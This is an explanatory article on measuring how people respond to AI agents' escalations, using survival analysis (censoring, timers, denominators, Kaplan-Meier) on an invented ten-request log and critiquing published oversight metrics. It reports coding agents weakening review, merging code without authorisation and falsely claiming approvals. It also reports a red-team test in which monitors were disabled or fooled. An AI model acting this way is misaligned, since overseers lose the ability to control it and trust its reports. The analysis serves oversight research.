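# Measuring how people respond to AI escalations: censoring, time windows and denominators

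## What can happen to an AI system's request for human attention, and what does the log record?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Many agents stop at certain points to ask a person to approve an action or make a choice. Software that monitors an agent can send a similar request when it detects something suspicious. An *escalation* is a request from an AI system or its monitor for a person to look at something or make a decision. The *reviewer* is the person who should respond.

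Requests for human attention are an ordinary part of how companies run agents. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who build agents and found that 68% of the systems in production or pilot use take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. The 2025 survey relied on the researchers' professional networks, and they do not present the percentage as a fixed estimate for the industry. The figure still suggests that a busy system can produce many escalations.

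Analysts use records of escalations to calculate figures such as the average response time and the share of requests that nobody answered. Both are harder to compute than they look, because some requests are still open when the analyst collects the records and others end without an answer. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with such waits. It takes its name from studies of how long patients live, where the same difficulty arises because many patients are still alive when the study ends.

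### From trigger to effect

Agentfield's *Human-in-the-Loop*, the documentation of a platform for running agents, gives an example from insurance. An agent processes 500 claims a day and approves most of them within seconds. A claim for $2 million arrives after a commercial property loss. A rule in the agent's code triggers a request for human review if the risk score is at least 70 out of 100 or the amount is at least $50,000. The agent sends the platform an identifier for the request, a link to a page where a reviewer can act, and an expiry time. The platform changes the status of the agent's run from running to waiting, starts the expiry clock and notifies the reviewer. The reviewer opens the link, reads the agent's analysis, and approves, rejects or asks for changes. The platform stores the decision with a timestamp and the reviewer's identity, and the agent resumes from where it stopped.

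Something other than the agent can trigger a request for human attention. An earlier version of Microsoft's guide to computer use in Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, described a detector that examined screenshots for hostile instructions while an agent operated a computer screen. The detector sent anything it flagged to a reviewer, who decided whether the run should stop. Microsoft's later guide warns that review requests depend on probabilistic model behaviour and may not appear in every situation where a person would want a pause. An escalation log doesn't record requests that were never raised, so response times can look excellent in a system that seldom escalates when it should.

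Notification can lag behind the trigger. Overslash, a permissions service for agents, waits one minute before alerting a person, in case another agent with more authority settles the matter. *Asynchronous Authorization*, from the identity company Auth0, describes a flow in which the agent's server immediately receives an identifier and then keeps checking for a result, while Auth0 sends the user a push message, text or email. The log may not record when the person opens the request. Agentfield's audit trail, for example, lists events for creation, decision and expiry, but not for a reviewer's first look. The same request can therefore have several response times, depending on which step is used as *time zero*, the moment from which the wait is measured.

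An approval can also fail to take effect. After a reviewer approves a request, Overslash creates a pending execution that lasts 15 minutes. By default the action runs immediately, but if it doesn't start within that window, the approval has no effect. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* covers an agent that runs commands on its owner's machine, where the software rejects an approved command if its text, working folder or session has changed since the request. In both cases a reviewer responded, so a measure of human response should count the request as answered even though no action followed.

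### The other endings

An escalation is *answered* if a person closes it by approving or refusing it. It has *expired* if a timer runs out first and the platform applies a default action. It is *withdrawn* if the agent, the user or the system cancels or replaces it before anyone decides. It is *open* if it has not yet closed at the *data cut*, the moment when someone extracts the records.

Withdrawals often have causes unrelated to the reviewer's speed. Overslash lets each agent have three pending requests and drops the oldest when the agent makes a fourth, so an agent that asks often can lose its earlier requests before anybody reads them. Users also withdraw requests, for instance when they change their minds about a task and interrupt a coding agent partway through it.

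A request can stay open for a long time. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's servers, describes a type of approval that can wait for months or years. Anthropic's guide for applications built on its Claude models allows a permission request to stay pending indefinitely. A developer who cannot keep a program running that long can save the session, let the program exit and resume later.

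### What happens when nobody answers

Every platform needs a rule for when nobody responds to a request. The common choices are to deny the action, proceed with it, keep waiting, or pass the request to another person.

The cautious way to handle an unanswered request is to deny it. In *What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?*, El Bruno (2026) built a sample with Microsoft's Agent Framework in which an agent asks to place a simulated share trade. If nobody answers, the sample repeats the question a few times and then denies the trade. It also denies the trade if the user cancels or the input fails. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, refuses a dangerous command when the approval prompt times out. OpenClaw denies by default when it has no screen to show the prompt on, although the owner can change that setting to allow everything. In Qoder's developer kit, the permission request fails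 with a timeout error, and Copilot Studio stops the agent's whole run.

Other products proceed without an answer. Cognition's *Interactive Planning* describes how Devin, a coding agent, presents a plan, waits briefly for feedback and then starts work unless the user has told it to wait. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting for waiting for Claude Code responses*, describes an option that makes Anthropic's coding agent continue when nobody answers a multiple-choice question. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight* covers agents that act on industrial data. A new agent asks for no approval. If a customer turns approvals on, the default response to silence is "Continue", so the agent acts as if a person had approved. Customers can choose to skip or reject instead, and HiveMQ recommends rejection for high-impact actions such as stopping a production line.

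The argument for proceeding without a reply is that delay can do harm and nobody may be on shift to answer. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lists approval systems without timeouts among the common mistakes, because an agent can then stall indefinitely. But AWS recommends notifying a second reviewer, escalating to management, or falling back on a safe action, which it takes to mean blocking the original action in most cases.

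When a request is passed to someone else, the log depends on whether the original request stays open, though the people involved would hardly notice the difference. Cloudflare's sample code sends a reminder after 4 hours and contacts a manager after 24, but the original request stays open, so the log has a single request with a long wait. In one of Agentfield's samples, the request expires before the code notifies a senior reviewer. The log then has an expiry, and the senior reviewer's response is recorded either in a new request or not at all.

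The time allowed before any of this happens varies enormously.

| Platform | Time allowed | What follows silence | Kind of setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Bruno's sample | 5 seconds, up to five times | Denial | Demonstration |
| Cognition (Devin's plans) | 30 seconds | Agent proceeds | Default |
| Qoder | 60 seconds | Request fails | Default |
| Nous Research (Hermes) | 5 minutes | Denial | Default |
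| Auth0 | 5 minutes, also the maximum | No access for the agent | Default |
| HiveMQ | 5 minutes | Agent proceeds | Default |
| Agentfield | 24 hours | Agent resumes with the result "expired" | Example in documentation |
| Cloudflare | 7 days | Agent reports an error and stops | Example in documentation |
| Anthropic (Claude applications) | No limit | Agent waits | Default |

Seven days is about 20,000 times as long as 30 seconds. The examples show what developers might copy, which is weaker evidence about practice than a default is, and El Bruno chose very short times to suit a live demonstration. Even among the defaults, an expiry rate of 20% might mean on Devin that users were content to let the plan run, but on a platform with a day-long timer it would suggest that nobody was checking the queue. Another possibility, raised by HiveMQ, is that overnight requests expire before anyone sees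 them.

### What reaches the log

A log can easily lose the distinctions between these endings. Cloudflare's sample audit table has columns for the workflow, the decision, who made it, when and why. The decision column accepts only "approved" and "rejected", so the table cannot record an expired or open request. It also has no column for the time of the request. The sample keeps that time in a separate list of pending approvals and deletes the entry as soon as someone decides. An analyst with only the audit table could count approvals but not calculate how long any of them took.

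Some records turn silence into refusal. HiveMQ advises customers who need a recorded human decision to reject on timeout, on the grounds that "the record covers the decision either way." This seems wrong as a description of human oversight. If nobody looked, no human decision exists, and an auditor needs a separate mark for the timeout to tell the two apart. In El Bruno's sample the mark is a line of text: an explicit "no" and an automatic denial both return the value false, and only the stated reason differs. One of Agentfield's sample programs goes further astray. It checks for approval, then for requested changes, and treats everything else as a rejection, so an expired request would produce a note that a reviewer had rejected the claim. (Agentfield does tell developers, on the same page, to handle expiry explicitly.)

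Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a fairly detailed log that can still be misread. According to Anthropic's guide to exporting its usage records, the software writes a decision event when an action is accepted or rejected, so a prompt that is still open has no decision event. If a user dismisses the prompt without answering, the software records a "reject", with a source label that separates it from an explicit "No". If the prompt itself fails, the event carries the label "config", which also covers actions that the settings decided without asking anyone. Before version 2.1.216, the software labelled those failures as user refusals, so a chart of refusals that spans the update could show a fall even if users had not changed their behaviour. The time spent waiting for permission appears in a separate trace, and tracing is off by default.

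AWS recommends that companies record the reviewer's identity, the times of notification and response, the operation, the decision and any onward referral. These fields describe answered requests well, but waiting-time statistics must also include requests that got no response. Each request therefore needs a start time, a closing time if it has closed, and a status of answered, expired, withdrawn or open. The log also needs a known data cutoff.

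### Five definitions

Write $T$ for the time from time zero until a request closes, in whatever way it closes. The *survival function* is the probability that a request is still waiting after time $t$:

$$S(t) = P(T > t)$$

If $S(30) = 0.4$ with time in minutes, 40% of requests are still waiting after half an hour. A request "survives" as long as nobody has dealt with it. The function starts at 1, assuming no request closes the instant it begins, and it never rises.

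The *hazard* is the rate at which requests close among those still waiting:

$$h(t) = \lim_{\Delta \to 0} \frac{P(t \le T < t + \Delta \mid T \ge t)}{\Delta}$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so the formula excludes requests that closed earlier. If 50 requests are still waiting at minute 10 and 5 of them close during the next minute, the hazard at that point is roughly 0.1 per minute. Each type of ending can have its own hazard, such as the rate of answers alone. The formula works poorly for a fixed timer because the hazard is zero until the deadline, when every remaining request closes at once. With real logs, calculating the fraction of requests still waiting that close at each recorded time avoids this problem.

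*Censoring* means knowing only that a request had waited at least so long, because observation stopped before it closed. Let $C$ be the time from time zero to the end of observation, usually the data cut. The log then contains

$$X = \min(T, C)$$

together with a mark showing which of the two came first. A request that began 15 minutes before the data cut and is still open has $X = 15$. Its eventual wait is unknown but not wholly so, since it must exceed 15 minutes. An analyst who deletes the row throws that information away, and one who enters 15 as the response time invents a response.

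A *competing event* is an outcome after which an answer can no longer happen. Expiry and withdrawal both qualify. Let $F_k(t)$ be the probability that a request has ended in way $k$ by time $t$, which statisticians call the *cumulative incidence* of that ending. At any time a request either is still waiting or has ended in exactly one way, so

$$S(t) + F_{\text{answered}}(t) + F_{\text{expired}}(t) + F_{\text{withdrawn}}(t) = 1$$

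Censoring and competing events are easy to confuse because in both cases the log contains no answer. A request still open at the data cut is censored, since a reviewer may answer it later, whereas a withdrawal is a competing event because it rules out any answer.

The *at-risk set* at time $t$ consists of the requests still waiting and under observation just before $t$. When observation of every request $i$ begins at its time zero, this is

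$$R(t) = \{\, i : X_i \ge t \,\}$$

A request leaves the set when it closes or when observation of it stops. Because the set is counted just before each moment, a request answered at exactly minute 10 still belongs to the set at minute 10. The size of the set is the denominator in most of survival analysis, and it shrinks as the wait goes on.

### A log of ten requests

The following log is invented and small enough to work through by hand. A 60-minute timer applies to every request. Time zero is when the system raised the request. The rows are sorted from the shortest recorded wait to the longest, not by order of arrival.

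| Request | Minutes recorded | Status at the data cut | What the row implies about an answer |
|---|---:|---|---|
| A | 2 | Answered | Came at 2 minutes |
| B | 4 | Answered | Came at 4 minutes |
| C | 6 | Withdrawn | None came, and none can |
| D | 10 | Answered | Came at 10 minutes |
| E | 15 | Open | None in 15 minutes, but one may still come |
| F | 20 | Answered | Came at 20 minutes |
| G | 25 | Withdrawn | None came, and none can |
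| H | 40 | Open | None in 40 minutes, but one may still come |
| I | 60 | Expired | None came, and none can |
| J | 60 | Expired | None came, and none can |

"Answered" includes both approvals and refusals. The log doesn't record whether the system denied the actions in the two expired requests or went ahead with them by default, because the waits are the same either way. Requests E and H are the only censored rows. If the analyst had extracted the records an hour later, both would have closed, because either request would have expired if it was still waiting.

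## Why do the usual dashboard figures mislead?

Software for approving agents' actions often comes with a dashboard. Ascend's *SLA and Escalation*, the documentation of one such product, lists an average response time, a timeout rate and a compliance rate, which is the share of approvals that arrive within the time promised in a service level agreement (SLA). Custodex's *Approval Workflows* lists counts of total, pending, approved, rejected and expired requests, as well as an approval rate and an average response time. Most figures like these, when calculated from the ten-request log, make the reviewers seem quicker or more reliable than they were.

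### Averages leave out the long waits

In the log, reviewers answered requests A, B, D and F after 2, 4, 10 and 20 minutes. The mean is

$$\frac{2 + 4 + 10 + 20}{4} = 9 \text{ minutes}$$

and the median, halfway between 4 and 10, is 7 minutes. A manager who saw "average response time: 9 minutes" would probably expect a new request to get an answer in about that time. But seven of the ten requests were still waiting after 9 minutes, and reviewers had answered only two of those seven by the data cut.

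The average wait is too low because it includes only requests that a reviewer answers before the timer runs out, before anyone withdraws the request and before the analyst extracts the records. The longer a wait would have been, the more likely it is to be left out. Using the median instead doesn't help. It limits the effect of a few extreme values, which is why analysts often prefer it for waiting times, but it can't account for long waits that are missing from the calculation.

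Ascend defines its average as "mean time to approval". Read literally, that also leaves out refusals. If reviewers spend longer investigating before they refuse than before they approve, leaving out refusals lowers the average further.

Records that give a timeout the same value as a refusal, as El Bruno's sample does, cause the opposite error. An analyst who trusted that value would treat I and J as refusals that took an hour each, so the mean would be

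$$\frac{2 + 4 + 10 + 20 + 60 + 60}{6} = 26 \text{ minutes}$$

and the expiry rate would be zero. The reviewers did exactly the same things in both versions.

Averages for individual reviewers can also mislead. Ascend breaks its figures down by approver, and when a request needs a new approver, the software takes into account each candidate's average response time, workload and availability. Someone who answers easy requests in a minute and lets the hard ones expire will have a low average. If the software favours low averages, it will send that person more requests.

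### One numerator, several denominators

Two requests in the log expired, and reviewers answered four within 30 minutes. These counts are undisputed, but the percentages calculated from them depend on which denominator the analyst chooses.

| Denominator | Requests | Expired | Answered within 30 minutes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All raised | 10 | 20% | 40% |
| Closed | 8 | 25% | 50% |
| Answered or expired | 6 | 33% | 67% |
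| Answered | 4 | – | 100% |

Dividing the expiries by all ten requests gives the share that the timer has closed so far. This figure is provisional because E and H are still open, and if both expire, it will be 40%.

Dividing by the eight closed requests gives an accurate rate for those requests, but it still involves a guess about E and H, because requests that finish early are not a fair sample of all requests. An answer can come after 2 minutes, whereas an expiry always takes 60, so requests raised in the past hour could include plenty of answers and no expiries. This is one of several ways the edges of a reporting period distort the figures.

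The 33% comes from leaving out withdrawals as well. It measures how often requests expire before a reviewer answers, when nothing else ends them first. That is a sensible measure if withdrawals have nothing to do with the reviewers, as when Overslash drops an agent's oldest request to make room for a new one. But if users withdraw requests because they are tired of waiting, leaving those requests out hides part of the delay. None of the three percentages uses the 15 and 40 minutes that E and H went unanswered, which a corrected expiry share must take into account.

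The spread is wider for the 30-minute target, from 40% to 100%. Dividing by all ten requests counts E as a failure, although a reviewer still had 15 minutes to meet the target. Dividing by closed requests removes E, but it also removes H, which had been waiting for 40 minutes and had already missed the target. The final figure for these ten requests will be 50% if E meets the target and 40% if it doesn't.

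The 100% is the share of answers that were prompt, so it would still be 100% if reviewers had answered one request quickly and ignored the other nine. Ascend's compliance rate appears to work the same way, since Ascend defines it as "% of approvals within SLA". Ascend's documentation shows how to set an alert that triggers when compliance falls below 90% over 24 hours. With a 30-minute target, the ten-request log would not trigger that alert if the software divides by approvals alone, even though two requests expired and a third has been open for 40 minutes.

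Custodex's separate counts are more useful than a ready-made rate because customers can choose the denominator. But its list of statistics has no category for withdrawals, so customers would need to find out whether Custodex counts withdrawn requests in another category or leaves them out of the total.

### A shorter timer makes reviewers look faster

Suppose the company in the example cuts its timer from 60 minutes to 12, and the reviewers behave exactly as before. They still answer A, B and D after 2, 4 and 10 minutes, and C is still withdrawn after 6 minutes. The other six requests had all waited longer than 12 minutes, so they now expire.

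| | 60-minute timer | 12-minute timer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean response time | 9 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| Median response time | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Answered | 4 | 3 |
| Expired | 2 | 6 |
| Withdrawn | 2 | 1 |
| Open | 2 | 0 |

The mean falls by about 40% because the company loses the answer to F, which would have come at 20 minutes and was the slowest of the four. No answer comes any sooner, but a dashboard would show the change as an improvement. A 3-minute timer would lower the mean further, to 2 minutes, but nine of the ten escalations would expire.

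This happens with any log, so long as the reviewers' behaviour stays the same. Let $A_c$ be the set of requests that reviewers answer before a timer of length $c$ runs out, and let $T_i$ be the wait for request $i$. The reported mean is

$$m(c) = \frac{1}{|A_c|} \sum_{i \in A_c} T_i$$

where $|A_c|$ is the number of requests in the set. Every wait in the sum is shorter than $c$, so the mean must be too. A longer timer can only add waits that exceed all the waits already in the sum, so the mean either rises or stays where it is. If the company doubled its timer to two hours and a reviewer answered request I after 90 minutes, the mean would go up from 9 minutes to 25.2. One more request would have had a human decision, and the dashboard would show slower service.

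Real reviewers may well hurry when the timer is short. The records would then reflect both faster work and missing slow answers, and you could not separate the two effects from the average alone.

Timers often differ within one product. Ascend's default settings allow 2 hours in total for requests with the highest risk scores and 24 hours for those with the lowest. The average response time for the riskiest requests therefore cannot exceed 2 hours, even if reviewers neglect them. A customer who compared the averages might conclude that staff prioritize riskier requests, when the timers alone could have produced the difference.

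The timeout rate is just as easy to change. By default, Ascend denies a request once its timer and list of backup approvers run out, but a customer can choose to hold the request indefinitely instead. In the example, requests I and J would then stay open. The timeout rate would drop from 20% to zero and the average response time would remain at 9 minutes, even though nobody had answered either request.

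### Anthropic's oversight figures

Developers have begun to publish similar figures about the agents they use themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out three things to measure: how much AI research AI does, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, noted that the release came days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. The definitions behind such figures matter a good deal if governments or rival companies are to rely on them.

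Anthropic named coverage, review latency and escalation rate as its three oversight metrics. A Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, reports that in August 2026 monitors covered 100% of agents' actions, the system blocked 0.002%, and people carried out about 50 reviews a week.

Park lists the speed of review among the things that Anthropic measures, but none of those headline results is a length of time. Any figure for review latency would need a definition, because the clock could start at the agent's action, at the monitor's flag or when the case reaches a reviewer, and the average might or might not include cases still waiting. "Review" could also mean a check by software or by a person. Suppose a monitor takes one second to check each of a million actions, and people take a day to review each of 50 of them. The average review time per action is about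 five seconds, which hides the day-long waits.

"Escalation rate" is ambiguous too. Ascend uses it for the share of requests that go to a backup approver, usually because the first one didn't respond in time, so a high rate suggests that reviewers are slow. Inside an AI company, a high rate of blocked or flagged actions would instead suggest that agents misbehave often or that the monitor is oversensitive. A block may also happen without any request to a person, in which case it isn't an escalation.

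### From actions to human reviews

The weekly count of human reviews has no denominator, so it is natural to try the blocked actions. A rate of 0.002% is one in 50,000. If each block led to exactly one review, then 50 reviews a week would imply

$$\frac{50}{0.00002} = 2{,}500{,}000 \text{ actions a week}$$

That looks too low. Park also reports that about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most heavily used internal platform. If that many ran all week, each would have acted only about once every two hours. Even if the usual number were a tenth of that, the gap between actions would be around 12 minutes, which is very slow for software that runs one command after another.

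People probably review only a small fraction of what the monitors block, or one review covers many blocks. At one action a minute, 30,000 agents would take about 300 million actions a week, and the system would block about 6,000 of them. Fifty reviews would then be less than 1% of the blocks. One action a minute is only a guess, so the true ratio could be quite different.

A low ratio isn't necessarily bad, because a block has already stopped the action and many blocks may be false alarms that aren't worth reviewing. But an outsider would want to know how many flags the monitors raise, how the company chooses which ones people see, and how many cases are waiting. People who completed 50 reviews in a week were keeping up if the monitors had sent them 50 cases, but if the monitors had sent 500, most of the cases were waiting or had lapsed.

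The unit of measurement also affects how small 0.002% is. If an agent takes 1,000 actions to finish a task, and blocks fall on actions independently, the chance of at least one block during the task is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00002)^{1000} \approx 2\%$$

In practice, blocks may cluster in a few troubled tasks, which would lower the share of tasks affected. Wheatley also describes agents that delegate dozens of tasks to sub-agents. If each sub-agent's steps count as separate actions, more delegation will lower the blocking rate whenever the number of actions grows faster than the number of problems.

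A larger gap lies between watching an action and noticing that something is wrong with it. Let $P$ be the number of actions that a person ought to see. The number on which a person actually decides is

$$P \times c \times d \times s \times a$$

where $c$ is the share of these actions that monitors cover, $d$ is the share of covered problems that they flag, $s$ is the share of flagged problems that go to a reviewer, and $a$ is the share of those that the reviewer answers. Anthropic's 100% is a value for $c$. If each of the other three were one half, people would decide on one problem in eight, and coverage would still be 100%.

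monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, keep coverage and detection apart in their proposal for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. One claim for the evaluators to test is that monitors are present wherever a company uses agents internally. A separate claim is that the monitors would detect an agent operating out of the company's control.

*When AI builds itself* reports Anthropic's estimate that the company's automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents if it had read every code change. Full coverage would still have missed about two-thirds of them. These bugs were probably harder to spot than most, because they had already got past skilled engineers, and a code reviewer isn't the same as a monitor that watches agents for misconduct.

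*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct figures for a different task, detecting users who try to misuse Anthropic's models. After each response, the model receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The denominator leaves out harmful conversations that both systems missed.

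The model's false-positive rate was 1%, or 10,000 false flags for every million harmless conversations, far more than a team could read at 50 a week. It therefore also gives each conversation a priority score for human review. The score is useful, but it partly determines which cases people see, and a serious case with a low score may wait indefinitely.

An agent might also try to avoid detection. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test in which a METR researcher played a misbehaving AI inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. However, METR thought this would be very hard for current models, because the monitors would also have seen their planning.

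In a table, Park recommends that outsiders ask for the detection rate on known misbehaviour and for independent attempts to defeat the monitors. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, which should let them measure $d$. They could also examine human review, the last step in the chain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that having an overseer present doesn't make oversight reliable, partly because long use of automated systems wears down the skills the overseer needs.

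### Problems that nobody escalated

Some of the most serious failures never reach an escalation log. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed other organisations' systems during a cybersecurity evaluation in January 2026. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The company didn't discover the incident until August. To investigate this and three similar incidents, it scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for closer review.

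If someone had escalated the January case on the day it was discovered and a reviewer had responded within an hour, the log would show a one-hour response to a problem about seven months old. Anthropic's metric also may not cover the case, because it concerns agents on Anthropic's own systems and an outside partner had built the evaluation. The metric can be 100% even if places outside its denominator have no monitoring at all.

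Agents can also get around review in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, used language models to judge about 8,600 real coding sessions, whether or not anyone had complained about them. In a public collection, 1.9% of 4,990 sessions (about 95) contained a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission. Some agents merged code without authorisation, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. An agent that invents an approval has no reason to ask for a real one, so studying response times would not uncover these cases.

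The rate was 0.0% in Transluce's own traffic, so 1.9% is not a general rate for coding agents. The 1.9% figure may also be too low for the public sessions, because Zhang designed the judging rules to avoid false accusations in severe cases.

Rules about when to escalate can miss problems even if every agent follows them. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines rules for deciding when an AI incident is serious enough to report. "Escalation" here covers more than asking a reviewer for a decision, but both depend on a trigger. The researchers wrote eight criteria and tested them on ten incidents involving cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, psychological harm and interactions between several AI systems.

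Before an escalation trigger can work, an organisation must define what counts as an incident and then collect the data that would reveal one. A gap in either step weakens the trigger, however well it is written. For example, a rule about prolonged distress will never fire if nobody records how long users spend in distressing conversations.

The paper identifies weaknesses in current frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on advanced AI developers. One is that they assess incidents individually and so miss harm that accumulates. Approval rules can have the same weakness. In Custodex's example rule, an agent needs permission for any transfer of $10,000 or more. An agent that made ten transfers of $9,000 would move $90,000 without triggering the rule, and the dashboard would show no expiries or delays.

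Another weakness is that the frameworks look for separate events, while some harms are continuous. Psychological harm from talking to AI systems may spread through a population without any moment that counts as an incident. For such harms, the researchers propose tolerance-based monitoring, an idea from financial regulation, in which an organisation would keep comparing the level of harm with a limit. The test used only ten incidents, so it can show that gaps exist, but it cannot estimate what share of incidents the rules miss.

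To estimate that share, someone has to examine cases that nobody escalated. If an auditor reads a random sample of $n$ of them and finds no problem, the true rate could still be above zero. The chance of finding nothing when the rate is $p$ is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. Finding nothing in 300 cases therefore supports an upper limit of only about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.002%, Anthropic's blocking rate, would require about 150,000 cases, which is too many for people to read carefully. A language model could read them, but the auditor would then have to measure how many problems the model misses, perhaps by planting known examples among the cases.

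## How can requests that are still open be counted fairly?

Of the logged requests, those with no answer yet are the hardest to handle. An analyst can leave them out or count them as failures, but these choices bias the result in opposite directions.

Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, illustrate the problem with a test to estimate what share of items lasts two years. Of 100 items put on test at the start of 1955, 70 fail in the first year and 15 in the second, leaving 15 still working. Another 1,000 items are added at the start of 1956, and by the end of that year 750 of them have failed and 250 are still working.

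Dropping the 250 items leaves 850, of which 15 lasted two years. That is 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call "an absurd result". Assuming that all 250 will last a second year gives 265 out of 1,100, or 24.1%. A better method counts the 250 items only for the one year they were observed. Of all 1,100 items, 280 lasted a year, or 25.5%. Of the 30 tested for a second year, 15 lasted through it, so the estimated share that lasts two years is half of 25.5%, or 12.7%.

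A request that is still open is like an item that is still working. Leaving out open requests makes reviewers look too fast. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* (Zabor, Pennell and Patil, 2026) describes the same bias in studies of cancer patients. Counting open requests as permanently unanswered makes reviewers look too slow, because some will get an answer later.

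Even a small share of open requests can greatly change the mean wait. Pull requests are a close parallel to escalations, since each one asks a software project's maintainers to accept or refuse a proposed change to the code. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) covers 49,770 pull requests from Galaxy, a platform for scientific computing. Only 1,394 of them (2.8%) were still open. Those with a decision had a median wait of 0.41 days and a mean of 20.85 days. Including the open requests would hardly change the median, but if each eventually took 1,000 days, the mean would rise to about 48 days.

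### The Kaplan-Meier estimator

The two-year calculation multiplies the share that lasted the first year by the share of that group that also lasted the second. The *Kaplan-Meier estimator* does the same with much shorter steps, one for each time at which an event occurs.

Let the event be an answer, so that $S(t)$ is for now the probability that a request is still unanswered after $t$ minutes. Let $t_1 < t_2 < \dots$ be the waits at which answers came. To be unanswered after $t_j$, a request must first be unanswered after $t_{j-1}$ and then get past $t_j$ as well:

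$$S(t_j) = S(t_{j-1}) \times P(T > t_j \mid T > t_{j-1})$$

If $n_j$ requests are at risk just before $t_j$ and reviewers answer $d_j$ of them at that moment, the natural estimate of the last factor is $1 - d_j/n_j$. Multiplying all the factors up to time $t$ gives

$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_j \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

where the hat marks an estimate. A censored request belongs to the denominators for as long as it was under observation, and then drops out. If an answer and a censoring have the same recorded time, the convention is to count the answer first.

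Kaplan and Meier called this the product-limit estimate and noted that Böhmer had proposed it in 1912, though later writers had overlooked it. They also showed that, of all possible distributions of waiting times, it makes the observed data most likely. An analyst therefore needn't assume that waits follow a particular mathematical shape.

In the ten-request log, reviewers answered A, B, D and F. Suppose for now that the other six are all censored: the withdrawals C and G, the open requests E and H, and the expiries I and J.

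| Minute | At risk just before | Answered | Factor | Share still unanswered |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.686 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.549 |

The number at risk falls by two between minutes 4 and 10 because B gets an answer and C leaves at minute 6. It falls by two again before minute 20 because D gets an answer and observation of E stops.

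One way to picture this is to give each request a starting weight of 0.1. When C leaves, its weight is split equally among the seven requests still waiting, which raises each of their weights to 0.114. The curve therefore drops by 0.114 when D gets its answer. E's weight then passes to the five requests that remain, so F's answer lowers the curve by 0.137. The weight of a censored request always goes to requests that had waited at least as long.

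The median wait is the time at which the curve reaches 0.5. This curve stops falling at 0.549, so the median is not reached within the hour. The average of the four answered requests had suggested a median of 7 minutes, when an estimated 80% of requests are still unanswered. An analyst can still report an earlier percentile. The curve first falls below 0.75 at minute 10, so reviewers answer the quickest quarter of requests within about 10 minutes.

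Requests I and J are the last to leave, both at minute 60, so treating them as censored doesn't affect the curve before then, but it does leave the curve undefined afterwards. For longer waits, the estimator shows only that the unanswered share is between zero and 0.549.

### How much can ten requests show?

The usual standard error for a Kaplan-Meier curve comes from *Greenwood's formula*. Major Greenwood derived a very similar one in 1926, in a report on how long cancer patients live. It is

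$$\text{SE}(t) = \hat S(t) \sqrt{\sum_{t_j \le t} \frac{d_j}{n_j (n_j - d_j)}}$$

For the log at 60 minutes this gives

$$0.549 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{10 \times 9} + \frac{1}{9 \times 8} + \frac{1}{7 \times 6} + \frac{1}{5 \times 4}} = 0.172$$

The common 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from 0.21 to 0.89. This is too wide a range to show much about the share of requests still unanswered after an hour.

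Even that range is probably too narrow. The sum gains a term only when a request is answered, so the standard error is the same at minute 60 as at minute 20, although the number of requests still at risk has fallen from four to two. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* warns that Greenwood's method understates the variance and gives an alternative that uses an effective sample size, the number still at risk divided by $\hat S(t)$. At minute 60 that is $2/0.549$, or 3.6 requests. The standard error rises to 0.26, and the interval covers almost every possible value.

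The simple interval also fails at the other end of the curve. At minute 2 it runs from 0.71 to 1.09, although a probability cannot exceed 1. The announcement of the *bpcp package for pointwise confidence intervals for a survival distribution* describes a better method for small samples, which gives the same intervals as the exact binomial method when nothing is censored. At minute 2, with nine of ten requests unanswered, the exact interval is 0.55 to 0.997.

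Each 95% interval around an estimated curve applies to a single time, so the true curve can easily fall outside the intervals somewhere. *Confidence bands in survival analysis* reports a simulation of 1,000 samples, each with 200 waits, in which the intervals contained the whole true curve only 38.8% of the time. An auditor making a claim about the entire curve needs a wider band designed for that purpose.

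The ten records show that 7 minutes is a poor summary of this log, but they are far too few to establish how long the team usually takes. The simple interval at minute 10 runs from 0.39 to 0.98, so the true median could be as short as 10 minutes, and the records set no upper limit on it. With 1,000 requests in the same proportions, the Greenwood standard error at 60 minutes would be 0.017, and the simple interval would extend about 3.4 percentage points each way.

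### Reading a curve

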